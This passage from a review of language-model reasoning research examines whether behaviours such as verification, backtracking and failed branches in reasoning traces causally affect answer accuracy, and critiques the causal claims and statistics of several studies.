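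Patterns from other kinds of problem sometimes worked just as well. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH was 92.5% normally, 92.3% with patterns from its own correct MATH traces and 93.2% with patterns from programming problems. On AIME25, patterns from MATH did better (63.3%) than patterns from programming (56.7%) or science (57.8%), but the difference is about two of the 30 problems.

Preventing a behaviour comes closest to estimating the second term in the causal formula. Wu and colleagues tried this in twelve ways with Qwen3-8B on GPQA, each time forbidding one behaviour after a particular pair of others. Ten of the twelve restrictions changed accuracy by less than 1.2 points. Accuracy fell most, by 2.6 points, when the model could not conclude directly after exploring and then verifying. Wu and colleagues treat this as a substantial effect, but baseline accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0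 points between runs, and the largest of twelve measured differences is likely to overstate the true effect.

### Removing failed branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, first measured associations with correct answers, then edited traces to test one of them. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and GPQA-Diamond. For each trace they measured its length, the share of its text spent on review (checking, restating or undoing earlier work), and the share of its steps in failed branches (lines of reasoning the model abandoned).

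To control for differences between questions, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's measurement and correctness, then correlated the differences. For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often correct. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, where traces with more review were more often correct. The share of failed steps was the most consistent predictor, correlating negatively with correctness for all ten models on both sets of questions. On mathematics, the correlations were clearest for the harder questions.

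Feng and colleagues next generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one whose trace had the smallest share of failed steps. On AIME 2025, this did roughly 5–13% better than choosing at random. The result only shows that failed steps predict wrong answers, though Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence. Similarly, a doctor who selected patients without a fever would get a healthier group even if lowering a fever cured no one.

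Their editing experiment is a much better test. They took 240 incorrect traces on the mathematics questions, 80 by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B, and cut each one off after its first failed branch and, separately, after its last. For each cut, the model continued eight times from each of three versions of the text, which kept the failed branch, removed it, or replaced it with a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

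| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. The text before the branch was the same in each comparison, so neither an easier question nor a better start can explain the gain. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt keeps biasing a model's reasoning after the model abandons it. In three of the four rows, a summary did nearly as well as removal, which suggests that the detailed text does more harm than the knowledge that an approach failed.

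However, all of these traces had ended in wrong answers, and this selection exaggerates the effect. Suppose the chance of success is 50% before a branch, and the branch either raises it to 70% or lowers it to 30%, with equal probability. The branch makes no difference on average. But 70% of the traces that end in a wrong answer had the harmful version, so the average chance of success after the branch, across all wrong-answer traces, is 42%. Removing the branch restores it to 50%, a gain of 8 points. Among traces that end in a correct answer, the same edit would lower the chance from 58% to 50%.

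The real branches had failed, so they were probably worse than neutral. The 14-point gain for DeepSeek-R1's last branch is well above the 8 points in this example. Making the same edits to correct traces would give a fairer estimate.

The experiment also doesn't test whether backtracking helps. Removing a failed branch removes the need to backtrack, and a model that doesn't need to backtrack will do better. A test of backtracking would keep the failed attempt in place, then compare continuations in which the model backtracks with continuations in which it has to continue the failed attempt.

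### Success rates from partial traces

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial trace as the model's chance of success when it continues from that point. They estimate it by having the model complete the same partial trace 128 times and counting the correct answers. If a passage raises the potential from 20% to 60%, the model is three times as likely to succeed from the end of the passage as from its start.

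Averaged over traces that end correctly, the potential provably never falls as the trace gets longer. By the same reasoning, it never rises on average over traces that end incorrectly. Cutting an incorrect trace back to an earlier point therefore tends to help, whatever the removed text contains.

Individual traces are much less regular. Bachmann and colleagues studied correct traces by six models on AIME 2024, leaving out questions that a model always solved. Depending on the model, the potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of traces. Between 36% and 62% had a sudden rise, which the researchers call an insight when it comes from completing a difficult step. Between 5% and 41% had a sudden drop, usually from an unproductive tangent.

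Some of the steps that mattered looked easy. In a problem about walking speeds, a small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the speed, which raised the potential only a little. Substituting that speed to find the remaining time looks much easier, but it raised the potential far more because the model often got that step wrong.

In some correct traces, the potential stayed near zero until just before the answer. Bachmann and colleagues link almost all of these late rises to lucky guesses. They occurred in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces and none of Qwen3-32B's. PMI counts these traces as ordinary successes.

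Researchers could combine this method with behaviour labels by measuring the potential before and after each check. A check could still be useful even if the potential stays flat. If a model can reliably do a long multiplication, its potential hardly changes when it does one, but skipping the multiplication could still ruin the answer. Similarly, the potential hardly changes after a check that the model would have made anyway. To measure the effect of such a check, researchers need completions in which the model can't make it.

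Partial traces can also help other models. When Qwen3-0.6B started from part of a trace by Qwen3-32B or by GPT-oss-20B, a model from a different family, it solved AIME 2025 problems that it could not solve on its own. Even the first 20% of a trace clearly helped. The help must have come through the text, since the two models share nothing else during the task.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

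On some tasks, the trace makes little difference to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting a trace short and forcing the model to answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is:

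CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how different the two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. If the model has a 90% chance of giving its eventual answer from the first token onwards, CIR is 0, because the rest of the trace doesn't change that chance. If the chance is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

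Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic problems, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They then trained a version of the model to answer directly, without a trace, and grouped the tasks by CIR and a related measure of whether the trace alone is enough to determine the answer. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the version with traces was on average about 5 points less accurate than the version without them. On tasks where either measure was high, it was 18 points more accurate.

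This limits what we can infer from PMI on tasks with low CIR. Verification might appear more often in correct traces on these tasks, perhaps because the model writes fuller traces for easier problems, but it can't be causing the correct answers if the model would have given them anyway. CIR could rule out a causal effect here before anyone runs a more demanding experiment.

A high CIR doesn't show that a trace is helpful, because CIR is based on the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A trace that changed a model's answer from right to wrong would also score highly. When Yu and colleagues added CIR to the training reward, the models came to depend more on their traces, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

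CIR also covers the whole trace, so it can't pick out one behaviour. For a more specific test, Li and colleagues propose changing the result of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model writes that a check has failed and then gives the same answer as before, the check probably didn't affect the answer.

### Behaviours that matter for later learning

A behaviour can also be useful in training without improving the answers a model gives now, because reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model backtracks badly in 2% of its traces and is correct 10% of the time whether or not it backtracks. The PMI between backtracking and correct answers is then zero. With practice, the model might learn to backtrack well enough to correct many of its wrong answers, whereas a model that never backtracks has nothing to practise.

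*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* tests this idea by lightly fine-tuning models to use four behaviours, including verification and backtracking, before reinforcement learning begins. Even models that had initially lacked these behaviours then improved significantly. The paper concludes that the behaviours are a causal factor in whether a model can improve through reinforcement learning.

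This causal claim differs from the one PMI might suggest. It concerns the model's accuracy after further training, so testing it means comparing models that start training with and without the behaviour, rather than comparing traces from one model. A behaviour that isn't associated with success before this training could still be worth teaching. According to the paper, the useful behaviours probably depend on the task, and it is still an open question which ones would support similar improvement in programming, games or creative writing.
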